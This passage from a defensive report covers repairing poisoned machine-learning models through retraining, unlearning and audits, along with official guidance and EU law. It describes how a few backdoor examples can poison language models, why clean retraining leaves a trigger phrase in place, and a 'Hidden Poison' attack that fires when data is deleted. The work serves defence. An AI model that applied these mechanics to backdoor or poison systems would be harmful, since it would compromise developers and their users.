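The safest repair is to train a new model from the clean snapshot with the same recipe as before, adding the later data the company has checked.

If the examples are genuine and only the labels are wrong, correcting the labels is better than deleting the examples. Of the 300 training emails containing "invoice", 240 (80 per cent) are really spam. Deleting the 180 relabelled emails leaves 120, of which 60 are spam, so the spam share falls to 50 per cent. The filter would still associate the word with spam, but less strongly than it should. Correcting the labels restores the share to 80 per cent.

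Retraining removes only the poison the team has found. If an attacker planted 500 backdoor examples and the team deletes 400, the remaining 100 might well be enough to plant the backdoor again, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to plant one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the team knows the source but may have missed some of its poisoned examples, it makes sense to leave out everything that source supplied.

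The NSA and its partners suggest adding more good data during training to outnumber the poison, so that the model "forgets" it. They say this works when there are few poisoned examples. It may not work against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned documents could plant one however much clean text was in the training data.

#### Repairs without full retraining

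When full retraining costs too much, a developer can try to repair the model with unlearning, the technique behind poison forensics. Used this way, unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the poison. Some methods achieve this exactly. For example, a company with 16 suppliers could train a separate model on each supplier's data and let the 16 models vote. It could then remove a supplier's influence by dropping that supplier's model. But each model would learn from only a sixteenth of the data, and the company has to set this up in advance.

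Most methods are approximate and work on an ordinary model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples, which a developer would rarely have, and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. The table shows some of their results for availability poisoning of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 1,250 of the 50,000 pictures poisoned.

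| Repair | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| More training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the old model except on the poison | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversal of the training steps for the poisoned pictures | 10.0% |

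The paper's title is too pessimistic for this kind of attack. Continuing to train on the clean pictures recovered 17 of the 20 lost points with a tenth of the compute, which a developer in a hurry might reasonably accept. Some of the other methods made the model worse, and reversing the training steps left it no better than guessing among the ten classes.

Targeted attacks and backdoors were harder to remove. The researchers poisoned 1.5 per cent of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small, old language model trained to judge film reviews. No method matched full retraining on both accuracy and removal of the poison. A method that helped with one model or attack often failed with another, so a developer can't choose a method based on its results with a different model or attack.

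The spam filter with the secret phrase shows why more clean training may not help. In a common kind of filter that adds up word weights, each training email changes the weight of the phrase by

−η × (p − y) × xₜ

where η is the speed of learning, p is the probability of spam that the filter gives the email, and y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. As before, xₜ is 0 in an email without the phrase, so clean emails leave the weight unchanged however many of them the company uses. To remove the backdoor, the company has to train on emails that do contain the phrase, with the right labels.

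Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results: poisoned examples move a model farther than clean examples do, and in directions that clean examples barely affect. Their supporting experiments used much simpler models, so this explanation is plausible but not established for large networks.

#### Checking that the poison has gone

Developers often check unlearning by testing whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most methods passed a standard test of this kind even though traces of the data remained. They found the traces by adding a slight, random pattern of noise to some training examples, too weak to affect performance, and keeping a record of each pattern. For each of these examples they then calculated

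I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise, ε is its typical size, and g describes how the model's loss would change if the input changed slightly. In a model that has never seen the noise, these values average about zero with a standard deviation of 1. Across 750 examples, chance would normally move the average by about 0.04, so an average of 0.2 would be clear evidence that the model still carries a trace. A developer could plant such harmless marks before training and use them later to test an unlearning method, but they can't prove that a particular backdoor has gone.

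Georgiev, Park and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, explain part of the difficulty. After perfect unlearning, the model's loss on each deleted example would match that of a model retrained without the deleted data, but developers can't know that target value without retraining. The examples also reach their targets at different times, so whenever the developer stops, the method has gone too far on some and not far enough on others.

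Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, 2,500 or 5,000 of which had flipped labels. One method, which pushes many of the model's values towards zero, was notably good at removing the effect of the flipped labels while preserving accuracy. Another preserved accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000. The paper concludes that success depends heavily on the type of attack and its settings. It assumes that the developer has already identified the poisoned data.

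Removing data can trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds two sets of examples that nearly cancel each other out, then asks the developer to delete one of them. Suppose the company has 100 trusted emails containing "invoice", 80 of them spam. A supplier adds 600 fake invoices, 400 labelled "spam" and 200 labelled "legitimate". The share labelled spam is now 480 in 700, or 69 per cent, and the filter still works. If the supplier later withdraws the 400, perhaps claiming a privacy problem, the share drops to 80 in 300, or 27 per cent, and fake invoices get through.

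The researchers demonstrated a subtler version that uses correctly labelled pictures and targets a single test picture. The company should therefore test the new model after any deletion as thoroughly as it would after adding data. It should retest the mistake that started the investigation, then check the trusted reference set and each slice.

### What the guidance advises and the law requires

Most of the official documents are advisory. NCSC says its principles are neither a complete framework nor a checklist. It recommends giving outsiders a clear way to report weaknesses in a model, and keeping logs good enough to investigate an attack that nobody noticed at the time. It also advises organisations to report incidents to NCSC where appropriate and share the details where possible, for example as a case study in MITRE ATLAS, but warns that publishing too much about a system can help future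 attackers.

For models that keep learning after release, NCSC advises developers to treat each retrained version as a new model and test it before release, possibly alongside the old one. They should also be able to trace an error to the data that caused it and restore an earlier version if that data was bad. A company that updates its filter every night would need to automate most of this.

Both the NCSC and the Australian Signals Directorate mention bills of materials. The Australian guide, published in October 2025, describes versions designed for AI as still emerging. A bill of materials can be no more accurate than the information suppliers provide, and it can list a poisoned dataset with its correct name and hash.

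Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later learning. The article doesn't prescribe specific methods, such as hashes, a bill of materials or full retraining.

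These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary office spam filter would normally fall into neither group.
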